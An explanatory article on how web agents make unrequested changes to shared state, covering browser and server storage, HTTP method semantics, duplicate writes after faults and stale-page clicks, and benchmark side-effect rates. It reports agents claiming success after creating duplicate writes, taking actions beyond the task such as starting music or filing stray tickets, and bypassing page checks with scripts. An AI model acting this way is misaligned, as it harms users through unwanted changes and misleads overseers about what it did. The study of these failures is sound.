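# Unintended changes to shared state by AI agents that use web applications

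## What can an agent change when it uses a web application?

A web agent is a language model that acts on web applications by clicking, typing, sending requests or running scripts in a page to carry out a task that a person has described in ordinary words. A web application is a site that stores data for its users, such as a shop, forum, mail service or booking system. Many tasks require the agent to change some of that data. A write is any action that creates, changes or removes stored data. A side effect is a change of state that the person did not ask for and the task did not require, such as a duplicate order or a privacy setting that no longer matches what the account's owner chose.

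Side effects do the most harm in shared state. This is state that another user, browser tab, environment or later attempt can read, or that affects what appears there. For example, an unintended row in a shop's order table remains after the agent's page closes, and staff may ship goods because of it, whereas a stray value in that page's memory is lost. Most such changes are accidents. Attackers can also steer an agent into making harmful changes, but that is largely a separate subject.

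### The agent's loop

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commercial browser agents and describes the loop that such agents run. Software attached to the browser describes the current page to the model. The model returns an action, such as entering text in a field or following a link, and the software carries it out. The loop then stops or repeats with the resulting page. One of the paper's sample tasks is to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check the user's calendar and reserve a table for a free time at the weekend. Nearly all of this task involves only reading, but making the reservation changes a record on someone else's server.

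*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the loop mathematically. WebArena is a test environment for web agents with four working sites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and the management system of an online store. The environment is a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, O the set of observations, and T: S × A → S the function that gives the next state for each state and action. At step t the agent chooses an action based on the task, the current observation and the history of earlier actions and observations. The action produces a new state and a new observation.

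The state is much larger than the observation. An observation in WebArena consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus, shown as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a condensed list of the page's elements with their roles and text). The state also includes the databases behind the sites. An action can therefore change a part of the state that the next observation leaves out, and the agent continues with no sign of the change. Zhou and colleagues also assume that T is deterministic. That is reasonable for sites they host themselves, but on a live site other people keep changing the state between steps.

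### Interface, requests and scripts

An agent that works through the interface can do what a person could do with a mouse and keyboard. WebArena's actions include clicking, hovering, typing, pressing key combinations, scrolling, switching tabs, going to an address and moving back or forward in the browsing history. Page elements can be numbered, so that "click [1582]" presses the "Add to Cart" button listed as number 1582 in the observation. A click that opens a menu looks the same as a click that places an order, so the effect can't be determined from the form of the action. Going back returns the browser to the previous address but does not undo a write, so an item added to the cart stays there.

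A user's actions on a site reach the server as requests in HTTP, the protocol of the web. An agent can also write and send such requests itself, for instance from a terminal with network access. (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, one of the eight products that Ukani and colleagues tested, operated a terminal as well as a cloud-hosted browser.) These direct requests bypass the page's safeguards, such as a greyed-out button, a warning dialog or a limit on the quantity field, leaving only the server's checks.

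Agents can also run JavaScript in an open page through the browser's automation interfaces. These scripts usually have the page's own rights, so they can overwrite data that the site keeps in the browser and send requests that carry the user's login. MDN's *Web Storage API*, a page in Mozilla's reference documentation for web developers, explains that outside code loaded through a script tag writes to the storage of the page that embeds it, just as the site's own code does. Code that an agent runs in the page has much the same access.

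Products differ in which of these routes the model can use. In the study by Ukani and colleagues, Claude for Chrome was a browser extension, Browser Use relied on automation protocols, and Anthropic's Computer Use controlled an entire desktop. An agent that controls a desktop can in principle use all three routes, because it can open a terminal or the browser's developer console.

### State in the browser

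Client-side state is the data kept in the browser. The most short-lived part is page memory, which holds the variables of running scripts and any text the user has typed but not yet submitted, and is normally cleared when the page reloads.

Cookies last longer. They are small pieces of text that a server sends to the browser and that the browser returns with later requests to the same site. One usually holds the session identifier that ties the browser to a logged-in account, so a script that deletes or replaces it can log the user out in every tab. Browsers match cookies by host name but not by port number, so two copies of an application on ports 3000 and 3001 of one machine receive each other's cookies, which can surprise developers who thought they had separated the copies.

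Web storage, in contrast, is separate for each origin, which is the combination of scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host and port. Its two forms, sessionStorage and localStorage, both hold key-value pairs. Each tab has its own sessionStorage for each origin, which survives a page refresh but is deleted when the tab closes. All tabs at one origin share the same localStorage, which persists after the browser closes. According to MDN's *Window* page on localStorage, the data has no expiry time, and the HTTP and HTTPS versions of the same site have separate stores. Calling localStorage.clear() deletes everything in the origin's localStorage, including entries that the agent didn't write.

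Data in localStorage belongs to one browser profile, which is the settings and saved data that a browser keeps for one user of a machine. Two customers of the same shop on two laptops have separate stores, and neither can read or damage the other's. Within a profile, tabs at the same origin share one store, which persists from one session to the next. Two people who log in to different accounts in the same profile also share that store, unless the application clears it at logout.

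The effect on the user's browser therefore depends largely on whose profile the agent uses. Ukani and colleagues found that some agents run in the user's main browser or profile, where everything the agent leaves in localStorage remains after it finishes. Browser Use opened the user's installed copy of Chrome but with a separate profile. In private windows, the browser deletes localStorage when the last private tab closes. Automation tools can also open a browser context, a separate session inside one browser with its own cookies and storage.

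A change to localStorage can take effect in other tabs at once. When one page changes the store, the browser fires an event in the other open pages of that origin, according to MDN's *Window* page on the storage event. javascript.info (2022), a JavaScript tutorial, notes that windows can exchange messages this way. If an application uses the event to log out all tabs together, an agent that removes the login entry in its own tab also ends the session in a tab where the user is halfway through a form. Changes to sessionStorage trigger the event only within the same tab, for example in an embedded frame.

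The remaining stores are less visible. IndexedDB is a database in the browser that applications use for larger amounts of data, such as offline documents. It is also separate for each profile and origin. A service worker is a script that the browser installs for a site and runs apart from any page. It can intercept the site's requests and answer them from saved copies, so an agent may read an old page after the server's data has changed. The browser's ordinary cache also holds copies of earlier responses. Many browsers now divide storage and caches further, giving content from another site a separate store for each site that embeds it.

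### State beyond the browser

Server-side state is the data the application keeps. A request to the application may pass through a shared proxy cache, a machine that stores responses and serves them to many users. If a faulty page enters the cache, people with no connection to the agent or its user can receive it.

On the server, the application keeps a session for each logged-in browser, which records details such as the account's identity and perhaps a half-finished checkout. Many applications also cache the results of slow calculations on the server, often for all users at once. Databases hold the lasting records. When most people talk about changing something on a site, they mean writing to a database, and other users may read the new value seconds later.

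An agent's write can add jobs to a queue, such as resizing an image or sending a receipt. The application may run these jobs after the agent has stopped, and deleting the original record does not always cancel them. Some jobs send data to outside services, where the application's owner cannot control it. A delivered email stays with its recipient, and a refund adds a second payment record without erasing the first.

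| Where the state is | How long it lasts | Who shares it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page memory | Until the page closes or reloads | One page | Reload, navigation, closing the tab |
| Cookies | Until their expiry date or the end of the browser session | All tabs of one profile, and the server | Expiry, the server, a script (for some cookies), the user |
| sessionStorage | As long as the tab | Pages and frames of one origin in one tab | A script, closing the tab |
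| localStorage | No expiry | All tabs and later sessions of one profile at one origin | A script, the user, the browser when space runs short |
| IndexedDB | No expiry | As for localStorage | As for localStorage |
| Service worker and its saved responses | Until removal | Pages of one profile within the worker's range of addresses | Unregistering the worker and deleting its copies, clearing site data |
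| Browser cache | Until the browser discards the copy | One profile, often divided by site | The user, the browser, some writes to the same address |
| Shared proxy cache | Until expiry or removal | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Expiry, a purge by the operator, some writes to the same address |
| Server session | Minutes to weeks, as the application sets | All tabs that send the same session cookie | Logout, expiry, sometimes a server restart |
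| Server cache | Seconds to days, as the application sets | Often all users | Expiry, the application, sometimes a restart |
| Database | Until deletion | Everyone with access to the records | Deletion, restoring an earlier copy |
| Queue | Until a worker process handles the job | The application and its workers | Processing, or removal by the operator |
| Outside services (email, payment) | By the rules of the other company | Recipients, banks, partner firms | Often nothing; a refund or cancellation adds a further record |

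Clearing a layer near the top of the table does not change the layers below it. For example, if an agent deletes every cookie in the profile, the browser loses its link to the session, but the order the agent placed remains in the database.

### Safe and idempotent requests

Every HTTP request names a method, which gives some indication of whether the request writes data. GET fetches a page or other data, POST submits data for the server to process, PUT replaces what is at an address, PATCH changes part of it, and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, also known as RFC 9110, calls a method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. GET is safe, as are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, which fetch information about a resource or a connection. This distinction lets search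 engines and browsers fetch pages automatically with little risk of damage.

The definition of a safe request concerns what the client asks for, but the server can make other changes when it handles the request. Most servers add a line to a log file for each request, whatever its method. Clicking an advertisement normally sends a safe request, yet the advertiser's account is charged. According to Fielding, the client is not responsible for these changes under the protocol because it did not request them, but this does not restore any data.

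Some applications break the convention. The standard gives the example of web-based editing software with addresses that end in "page?do=delete", where opening the link is enough to delete the page. Site owners are required to disable such actions for safe methods, because otherwise an automated process that follows every link will trigger them. A web agent is also an automated process, and in WebArena it can open such a link with the ordinary "go to this address" action.

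Opening a well-behaved page can also cause writes, because the page's scripts may send further requests as soon as they load. Google's search crawlers, which are meant only to read pages, offer some evidence of how often this happens. http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, a developers' reference, reports from Google's search team that HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests, and that scripts start them while the crawler renders a page. That share includes read-only methods and leaves out POST.

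Conversely, many applications use POST requests to read data, often because a long search query does not fit well into a URL. Reschke (2026) observes in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that an outsider cannot readily tell such a request from one that writes. The document, published in June 2026 as RFC 10008, introduces a safe method, QUERY, for these cases. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, expects adoption to take years. Until then, a rule that allows GET requests and blocks POST requests will let some deletions through and stop some harmless searches.

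A method is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as one. All safe methods are idempotent, as are PUT and DELETE. MDN's *Idempotent* adds that POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be. Idempotence matters when a connection fails and the client has no confirmation that its request arrived. A PUT that sets a quantity to 1 leaves it at 1 however often the client sends it, whereas sending a POST that adds one item twice may add two. Fielding advises against automatically repeating a non-idempotent request unless the client can tell that repeating it is harmless or that the first attempt never took effect. An idempotent request can still do harm, for example if a DELETE is sent to the wrong record.

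Even a correct request may change more than the resource at its address. In Fielding's example, a PUT to the current version of an article also creates a new entry in the version history and perhaps links between the two. A server may answer a DELETE with the code 202, which means the deletion will probably succeed but has not happened yet. An agent that checks immediately may therefore still find the record. A successful PUT or DELETE makes the caches it passes through invalidate their stored copies for that address, but other caches may keep serving the old version.

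### One item in a shopping cart

Suppose a user's cart holds a kettle and the user tells an agent to add one blue mug. The run is the agent's attempt at this task, from the starting state until the agent stops. The write the user wants is a new line in the cart. The postcondition requires that the requested change was made, so the cart must contain one blue mug at the end. The frame condition requires that nothing else changed, so the kettle, the delivery address, the newsletter settings and the list of past orders should be as they were at the start.

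To write these conditions with sets, let D be all the differences between the starting and ending states, R the requested changes, and N the changes needed to complete the task, such as a renewed session cookie. The postcondition holds if D contains all of R. The frame condition, with allowance for necessary changes, holds if every change in D is in R or N. Any other change in D is a side effect, assuming that nobody else changed the state during the run. If the run ends with the mug in the cart and a new newsletter subscription on the account, the postcondition holds but the frame condition fails.

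Applying these definitions takes judgement about how strictly to write the postcondition and which changes to include in N. If the cart ends up with two mugs, the postcondition "the cart contains a blue mug" passes, but "the quantity is one" fails. The boundary of N is hard to draw for changes like those to a "recently viewed" list. Many shops add each product that a customer views to such a list, and the agent could hardly find the mug without viewing it. The user will not mind, but if a second agent is later asked what the customer viewed last, the correct answer will have changed.

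A verifier is a program that decides whether a run completed its task. When the task is to place an order, for example, Zhou and colleagues check the postcondition that an order now exists. A reset restores the environment to its defined starting state before another run, and WebArena includes scripts for this. What a reset has to restore depends on how the shop was built. One shop may keep the cart in localStorage, another in the server session, and a third in a database under the customer's account, and the page may look the same in all three. Clearing the browser's data empties the cart in the first shop. In the second, it disconnects the browser from the cart, which stays on the server until the session expires. In the third, the cart's contents reappear as soon as the customer logs in.

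## How does an agent write something nobody asked for?

An agent can cause a side effect even while following its task closely. It may open a link that deletes a record, repeat an order whose confirmation never arrived, try out a switch that takes effect immediately, run a script that removes more data than necessary, or click on a page that has changed since the agent last observed it. The cause can be the model's decision, the application, or the browser tool (the software that connects the model to the page).

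### Reading that writes

The best-known case of software destroying data by reading web pages involved Google Web Accelerator, which did not use a language model. Google released a test version in May 2005. People installed it alongside their browser to make pages load faster. It prefetched pages, requesting the ones behind links before the user clicked them. Search Engine Watch's *New Google Software Attempts to Speed Up Your Web Browsing Experience*, a report from the launch, describes an algorithm that chose pages partly from mouse movements and partly from the overall traffic to each site.

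Within two days, some users of Backpack, a new personal organiser from the software company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company explained the cause in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on its blog, Signal v. Noise. Backpack had ordinary links with labels such as "delete this", and requesting a link's address was enough to delete the data. The accelerator worked inside the user's logged-in browser, so the server treated its requests as the user's own. It also requested the addresses without triggering the JavaScript dialog that should have asked for confirmation.

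Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few 37signals customers had complained of deleted accounts, a more serious loss than the missing pages in the company's own post. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Its president, Jason Fried, conceded that deletion should technically use a button rather than a link. Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark because links that perform functions such as deletion usually have one. She said this assumption might be wrong. Another user could no longer read his webmail, apparently because the accelerator kept following the "sign out" link.

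Developers disagreed about who was to blame. Some commenters on the 37signals post quoted the HTTP rule that GET requests should only retrieve data. David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, replied that crawlers had never reached pages behind a login, so many applications had broken the rule there without harm. The programmer Ian Bicking also thought that Google should have designed for the web as it was. He wrote in *Google at it again* that a later version of the accelerator again followed links such as "delete this" and "logout". It remained unclear exactly what made the accelerator follow a link. 37signals wrote that it in effect clicked every link on a page. But one commenter found that it fetched links only after the mouse had rested on them for about half a second, and another lost no data on pages with delete links.

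A web agent is often logged in with the user's rights, and it opens links to find out where they lead. When it clicks a link, the page's confirmation dialog normally appears, although some automation tools accept or dismiss such dialogs automatically. The dialog doesn't appear if the agent goes straight to the link's address.

Most writes caused by reading are smaller. A search box may save each query to the user's history, and on some sites a new query even creates a public page. Opening a message marks it as read, so its owner may overlook it. One developer in the 2005 discussion had built systems in which opening a record for editing locked it for everyone else. There, an agent that opens 20 records to compare them can lock colleagues out of all 20. Many editors save drafts automatically, so if an agent types a few words into a product description to test the field and then leaves, the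 next person to open the product may find an unfinished draft.

A read request can also store a copy of the page in a cache. This is usually harmless and makes the next visit faster, but if a site wrongly marks a personal page as suitable for everyone, the cache can show it to other people. Google confirmed to Hicks that on as many as five sites, Web Accelerator had shown people pages with other users' names on them. Mayer attributed this to how the sites had set their cache-control headers, which specify what caches may store. She added that the viewers weren't logged in as those other users and couldn't act for them. An agent that opens its user's account page on such a site can expose the page to strangers.

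### Repeating a write after an unclear response

Suppose an agent presses "Place order", the page stays blank, and the agent presses the button again. If the first request reached the server, the customer now has two orders. The agent can't tell from the blank page whether the request or the reply got lost.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy between web agents and the sites of three benchmarks to add ten-second delays, server errors and late-loading scripts. The agents' success rates dropped significantly. The researchers expected a capable agent to refresh the page and try again, as a person would, and they also tried prompts that told it to refresh. Refreshing works well for pages that only display information, but after a form submission it can send the form a second time.

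*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts duplicate writes by AI agents across 25,930 runs with nine models. Jiapeng Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built a test environment called LIMBO with six simulated services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In most runs, LIMBO introduces a fault into one of the agent's writes. A separate ledger records every write that takes effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The agents called the services directly instead of clicking through web pages.

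The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for six frontier models, the most capable ones in the study, and for two weaker models. (The ninth model, GPT-4.1, did not complete all its runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures.)

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
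| The service executed it but reported an internal error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The service executed it 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice and the service executed both copies | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models did well after a lost reply because they usually looked up the record before trying again. This check fails when the first request is still on its way. The agent finds no record and sends the request again, and both requests take effect. When a single request is delivered twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

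Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a delayed request is executed exactly once. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. The service may never execute it, or it may execute it at t₀ + δ, with the result becoming visible after a further delay λ. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request within some time T. If δ is greater than T + λ, every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result in both cases. The agent therefore resends the request in the second case too, and the service executes it twice.

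Waiting helps if a request can stay in transit no longer than a known time Δ. The agent can then wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, look up the record, and send the request again only if the record is missing. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, software that assumed a limit of 120 seconds prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour prevented duplicates in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. Services rarely publish such a limit. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute on their own initiative before repeating a delayed request created a duplicate. Almost all of them waited for the documented visibility delay, but they counted it from the error message, before the request had taken effect.

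Frontier models created fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up the result of a write than when they could check an unreliable record. In runs where a faulty write took effect, they created duplicates 13% of the time if they could not look up the result, compared with 28% to 31% for non-idempotent writes that they could look up. Without a way to check, the models mostly asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

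A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a write. The service executes each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li added keys to every write that lacked them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents used the keys without being told to. A retry is safe only if it carries the same key as the first attempt. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and the duplicate rate was 0%. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries produced a duplicate.

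Some web forms have a hidden field containing a one-time token, which works in a similar way. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a study of how to make browser agents safer, Iqbal (2026) notes that the browser submits hidden fields with a form even though they are missing from the accessibility tree. An agent that relies on this tree can't see whether the form has such a token. If the agent reloads the form before trying again, it may receive a new token, and the server will then treat the second submission as a separate order.

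The duplicates often go unnoticed. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Each task in the study ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, which ordinary users rarely add. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

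Li's percentages apply to runs in which a write went wrong, so they do not show how often agents duplicate everyday orders. There were no duplicates in runs without a fault. However, agents do sometimes repeat writes when no fault has been deliberately introduced. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports repeated payment requests in recorded runs.

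Similar problems arise when the agent runs on one machine and acts on another. *Nexus* (2026), a paper by Nexilume Research about its own platform for running agents, describes a test in which an Android phone pressed an "Apply" button but the report of the click never reached the central server. In all six attempts, the server still listed the command as running. When the experimenters issued a new command, the phone pressed the button again, and the number of clicks rose from six to twelve. In another test, they stopped the process managing a task halfway through. A replacement process restarted the task from the beginning, so each task added twelve lines to a file instead of six.

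### Clicking to find out what a control does

An agent that doesn't recognise a control may click it to see what happens. This is harmless if the control opens a menu, but a switch on a settings page may take effect immediately. On other sites, a switch that looks the same has no effect until the user presses "Save", so an agent that has learned from those sites may change a live setting by accident.

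Reversing a click does not always undo all its effects. Turning a "share with team" switch on and off again may restore the setting, but the team may already have received an email. Archiving and then restoring a conversation may move it to the top of a colleague's inbox.

The agent's description of the page often doesn't show what an action will change. Iqbal points out that neither an element's HTML tag nor the accessibility tree always shows what the element does. For example, an attribute can turn a plain block of text into a button, and scripts can define new kinds of element. Iqbal's system labels each element with the actions it allows, such as following a link or submitting a form, and rejects a click on a heading that isn't part of a link or button. These labels can show that a button submits a form, but not whether submitting it updates an address or cancels a subscription, because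 that depends on the server's code.

Submitting a form can also change settings the agent never touched, because the browser sends all of the form's active fields. Suppose an agent presses "Save" on an account page to see if an error shows that information is missing. If there are no errors, the application saves the form and subscribes the user to a newsletter because the site had ticked that box in advance.

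There is little evidence on how often agents do this, because a record of the resulting changes doesn't show why the agent acted. In one run that Abrich examined, an agent told to add songs to a queue also started the music, using the application's programming interface rather than its buttons. The agent may have been testing the player, or it may have assumed that the user wanted to listen.

### Scripts that change storage and skip checks

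Running a script in the page can be faster than clicking through it, and may be the only way past a broken control. However, a script can bypass checks that depend on events, the signals the browser sends to the page's code when a user does something. When a person edits a quantity field, these events can prompt the page to check the limit, recalculate the total and save a draft. If a script sets the value directly, the browser doesn't send the usual events. Suppose a shop limits orders to 10 items and an agent's script sets the quantity to 500. The page's check never runs, and the form may send 500 to the server. In other applications, the page's code keeps its own copy of each value, so the field displays 500 but the application still orders the original quantity.

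The timing of events matters even with normal typing. Abrich studied a page script that checks for changes to fields outside the task in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software. A drop-down list sends a change event as soon as the user picks an option, but a text field sends it only when the user moves to another part of the page. If the agent fills in a text field last and then presses "Submit", the event comes just before the page reloads, so an application that relies on it to save or check the field has very little time to do so.

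Scripts can also change the data that an application keeps in the browser. The following example is invented, but it uses the normal behaviour of localStorage. A customer support application stores three entries:

- `dialog_open`, which tells the page to display a welcome dialog
- `draft_812`, an unsent reply to a customer
- `auth_token`, which keeps the user logged in

Suppose a dialog gets stuck and covers the page. The agent runs `localStorage.clear()` and reloads, which removes the dialog but also deletes the user's unsent reply and login token. The application never sent the reply to the server, so nobody can recover it from there. The user has to log in again, and other tabs that read the same token may stop working. Running `localStorage.removeItem("dialog_open")` would have removed only the entry that caused the problem. If the application had kept its login in a cookie, the user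 would have stayed logged in but still lost the reply.

Adding or changing an entry can also cause lasting problems. If an agent's script saves a shopping cart in a format the page can't read, the page may crash every time it loads, even after the user restarts the browser.

### Acting on an outdated view of the page

A model may take several seconds to choose its next action, and the page can change in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes the Forbes homepage and decides where to click. An advertisement then loads over part of that area, and the click opens the advertiser's site. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and waited.

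Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state of the page when the agent observes it, s_u for the state when the action takes place, and Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The problem occurs when the page has changed in a way that affects the action:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A change elsewhere on the page, such as a new headline, meets only the first part of the condition. The button may also stay in the same place while the data around it changes. For example, an agent with a spending limit of 50 may see a price of 48 and decide to buy, but the price rises to 55 before the agent presses the button. Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents and found that the problem was widespread. Their paper mainly covers attackers who time such changes deliberately, but ordinary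 advertisements and price updates can have the same effect.

*Nexus* reports a small experiment with a safeguard against this problem. An agent controlled a Chrome browser showing a page with option A selected, and it planned to apply A. A separate program then changed the selection to B. The platform gives each snapshot of the page a revision number, and the agent can send this number along with its action. If a newer snapshot exists, the platform rejects the action. The experimenters made only two attempts under each of four conditions:

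| Condition | Result in both attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent took a new snapshot and updated its plan | The page applied the option in the new plan |
| The agent took a new snapshot but sent the old revision number | The platform rejected the action |
| The agent sent no revision number | The page applied B, although the agent intended A |
| The page changed but the agent took no new snapshot | The page applied B, although the agent intended A |

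Repeating the whole experiment once produced the same results. The last condition reveals a gap in the safeguard: the platform compares the agent's revision number with its own latest snapshot, so it can't detect a change to the page until someone takes a new snapshot. The experimenters caused each mismatch themselves, so the test does not show how often agents act on outdated views in normal use.

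Jiang and colleagues avoid this gap by monitoring the page itself. Their software records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model is choosing an action. Just before carrying out the action, the software checks whether any of these changes could affect it and, if so, cancels the action and notifies the user. This shortens the risky period from several seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The software can still miss a server change that has not yet reached the page.

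Earlier observations can also mislead the model. The agent in *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) reproduces reported faults in web applications. It receives only the latest browser state and a summary of recent history, so that it doesn't mistake an old page for the current one. This doesn't help if the latest page is out of date, for example because it came from a cache.

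A cached page can lead an agent to make a requested change twice. In an invented example, a shop sells a lamp for 20.00, and its owner asks an agent to raise the price by 10%. The agent does so, and the database now contains 22.00, but the cached product page still shows 20.00. The agent concludes that the change failed and tries again. Repeating the request does no harm if it sets the price to 22.00, but if it raises the price by 10%, the second attempt brings the price to 24.20.

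Setting an exact price is safe only if the agent calculates that price only once. Suppose the agent restarts after the first change, reads 22.00 from the database and follows the owner's instruction again. It will calculate a new target of 24.20 and set that price.

The agent could also flush the cache to see the current price. The page would then show 22.00, but every user of the shop shares that cache, and the server would have to build each page again, which could slow down a busy site. If the shop's management system reads directly from the database, the agent could look up the current price there without affecting anyone else.

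Li's results suggest that outdated records lead to repeated writes. Among runs in which the reply got lost and the agent checked before retrying, 13.4% produced a duplicate when the record could lag behind the actual data, compared with 0.8% when the record was always current.

### Separating agent errors from other faults

The same unwanted change can have different causes. If a customer ends up with two orders, the final state of the database doesn't show whether the agent, the browser tool or the application was responsible. A comparison of the records from each stage can show where the second order came from:

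| Source of the fault | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model decided to press "Place order" again | Two decisions and two requests |
| Browser tool | The tool repeated the click or the request by itself | One decision and two requests |
| Application | The server processed the same request twice | One decision and one request |

*WebFovea* (2026), which presents an agent that works from screenshots, gives a more detailed way to look for faults in the browser tool. It divides each step into four stages: the tool must interpret the model's reply correctly, carry out the intended action, report the result, and show the model what it needs to see next. A fault at any stage can cause an unwanted write. For instance, the tool may click slightly beside the intended button and hit "Delete" instead. It may also report that a successful click failed, or take a screenshot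 that leaves out the confirmation message. In the last two cases, the model's decision to try again may be reasonable given the tool's output.

For faults that an immediate check could resolve, Li found that the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that the analysis could explain, and the design of the service for 30%. For delayed requests and double deliveries, the service accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. A better model can therefore prevent many duplicates of the first kind but few of the second. The choice of agent software made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% across four programs. Adding automatic retries that the model couldn't see did much more harm, reducing the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

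Several parts of the system can also share responsibility. In the localStorage example, the agent deleted far more than it needed to, but the application had kept the only copy of the draft in the browser. When a request may still be on its way, the agent can avoid a duplicate by stopping and reporting that the outcome is uncertain, even though the service caused the problem.

A safeguard in the tool can make the agent less likely to stop and ask for help. Li tested one that checked the records before allowing a retry and notified the model that it would do so. When requests were delayed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs with the safeguard and 12% without it. The model relied more on the check, which couldn't detect requests still on their way, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

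## How common are unrequested changes, and do benchmark checks catch them?

Li's duplicate rates apply to runs in which a write had already gone wrong. To find out how often agents cause side effects in ordinary tasks, researchers have to review and label complete runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) includes such labels for 1,302 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

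### Rates in recorded runs

The tasks came from five benchmarks. WebArena's tasks run on self-hosted websites. VisualWebArena adds tasks that require looking at images, such as buying the television with the widest bezel. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ consist of office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and personnel matters. In AssistantBench, the agent answers questions using real websites.

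Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each run. They recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it repeated actions without making progress, and whether it performed "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects." An agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one gets the side-effect label even if it also buys the right product.

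The paper doesn't state how often the experts gave this label, but readers can work it out from the results for model judges, which are language models that review runs in place of people. A judge's recall is the share of the labelled runs that it finds. Versions of one judge had recall values of 31.9%, 70.8% and 76.4%, and the smallest number of labelled runs that fits all three is 72, out of 1,106 runs in the test set. The same arithmetic gives a figure for each environment:

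| Environment | Runs with the side-effect label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 28 of 276 | 10.1% |
| WebArena | 21 of 310 | 6.8% |
| WorkArena++ | 18 of 348 | 5.2% |
| WorkArena | 2 of 64 | 3.1% |
| AssistantBench | 3 of 108 | 2.8% |
| All | 72 of 1,106 | 6.5% |

The last two environments have too few cases for a reliable comparison, and the published results do not allow the same calculation for each of the four models. The label also covers actions that could have had side effects, so some of the 72 runs may have left no lasting change. But the experts may have missed some changes, because they worked mainly from screenshots, which don't show every change in a database. Two annotators who reviewed the same WebArena runs agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, but that figure doesn't cover side effects, which are arguably harder to judge.

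All four models date from late 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ServiceNow, the code-hosting service GitLab and the business software ERPNext. Some of the tasks ask only for information, so any write during them is unrequested. Agents that worked from a terminal made unrequested writes in 9 of 465 such tasks (1.9%), and agents with a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). Duplicate writes were rare, and the grading programs couldn't detect them.

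Both kinds of agent called the platforms' programming interfaces directly, so the rates may not hold for agents that click through pages. The agents with fixed tools may have had a lower rate partly because they could do so little. On ServiceNow they completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks, because many tasks needed actions that their tools didn't offer. One of these agents had to order an iPad Pro but had no tool for placing orders, so it created a support ticket instead. The order failed, and the ticket remained as a side effect.

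Older runs from the AppWorld benchmark show how often agents repeat a write when no fault has been deliberately introduced. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player, which agents operate by calling their interfaces. Its creators released 8,190 runs from 2024, by 14 combinations of agent and model. Abrich found that 249 of these runs created a payment request and that 29 of the 249 (12%) made the same request twice. In six of those 29 runs, the database ended up with two identical new requests. In the other 23, the second call may not have taken effect.

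*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) presents AutoElicit, a method for finding realistic, harmless instructions that lead agents to take seriously unsafe actions. It found such instructions for several leading commercial and open models, with no attacker involved. Because the method searches for failures, its results can't be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use.

The rates above range from 0.4% to about 12%, but they measure different things: actions that might cause harm, writes during read-only tasks, and repeated calls. None of them measures how often today's web agents make unrequested changes in general.

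### Model judges

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers often use model judges instead. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues asked model judges the same three questions that the experts answered. The detailed results for side effects come from a judge based on GPT-4o mini. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that experts had also labeled as having side effects, was between 6.5% and 7.2%. Experts gave 6.5% of all runs that label, so flagging runs at random would have given about the same precision.

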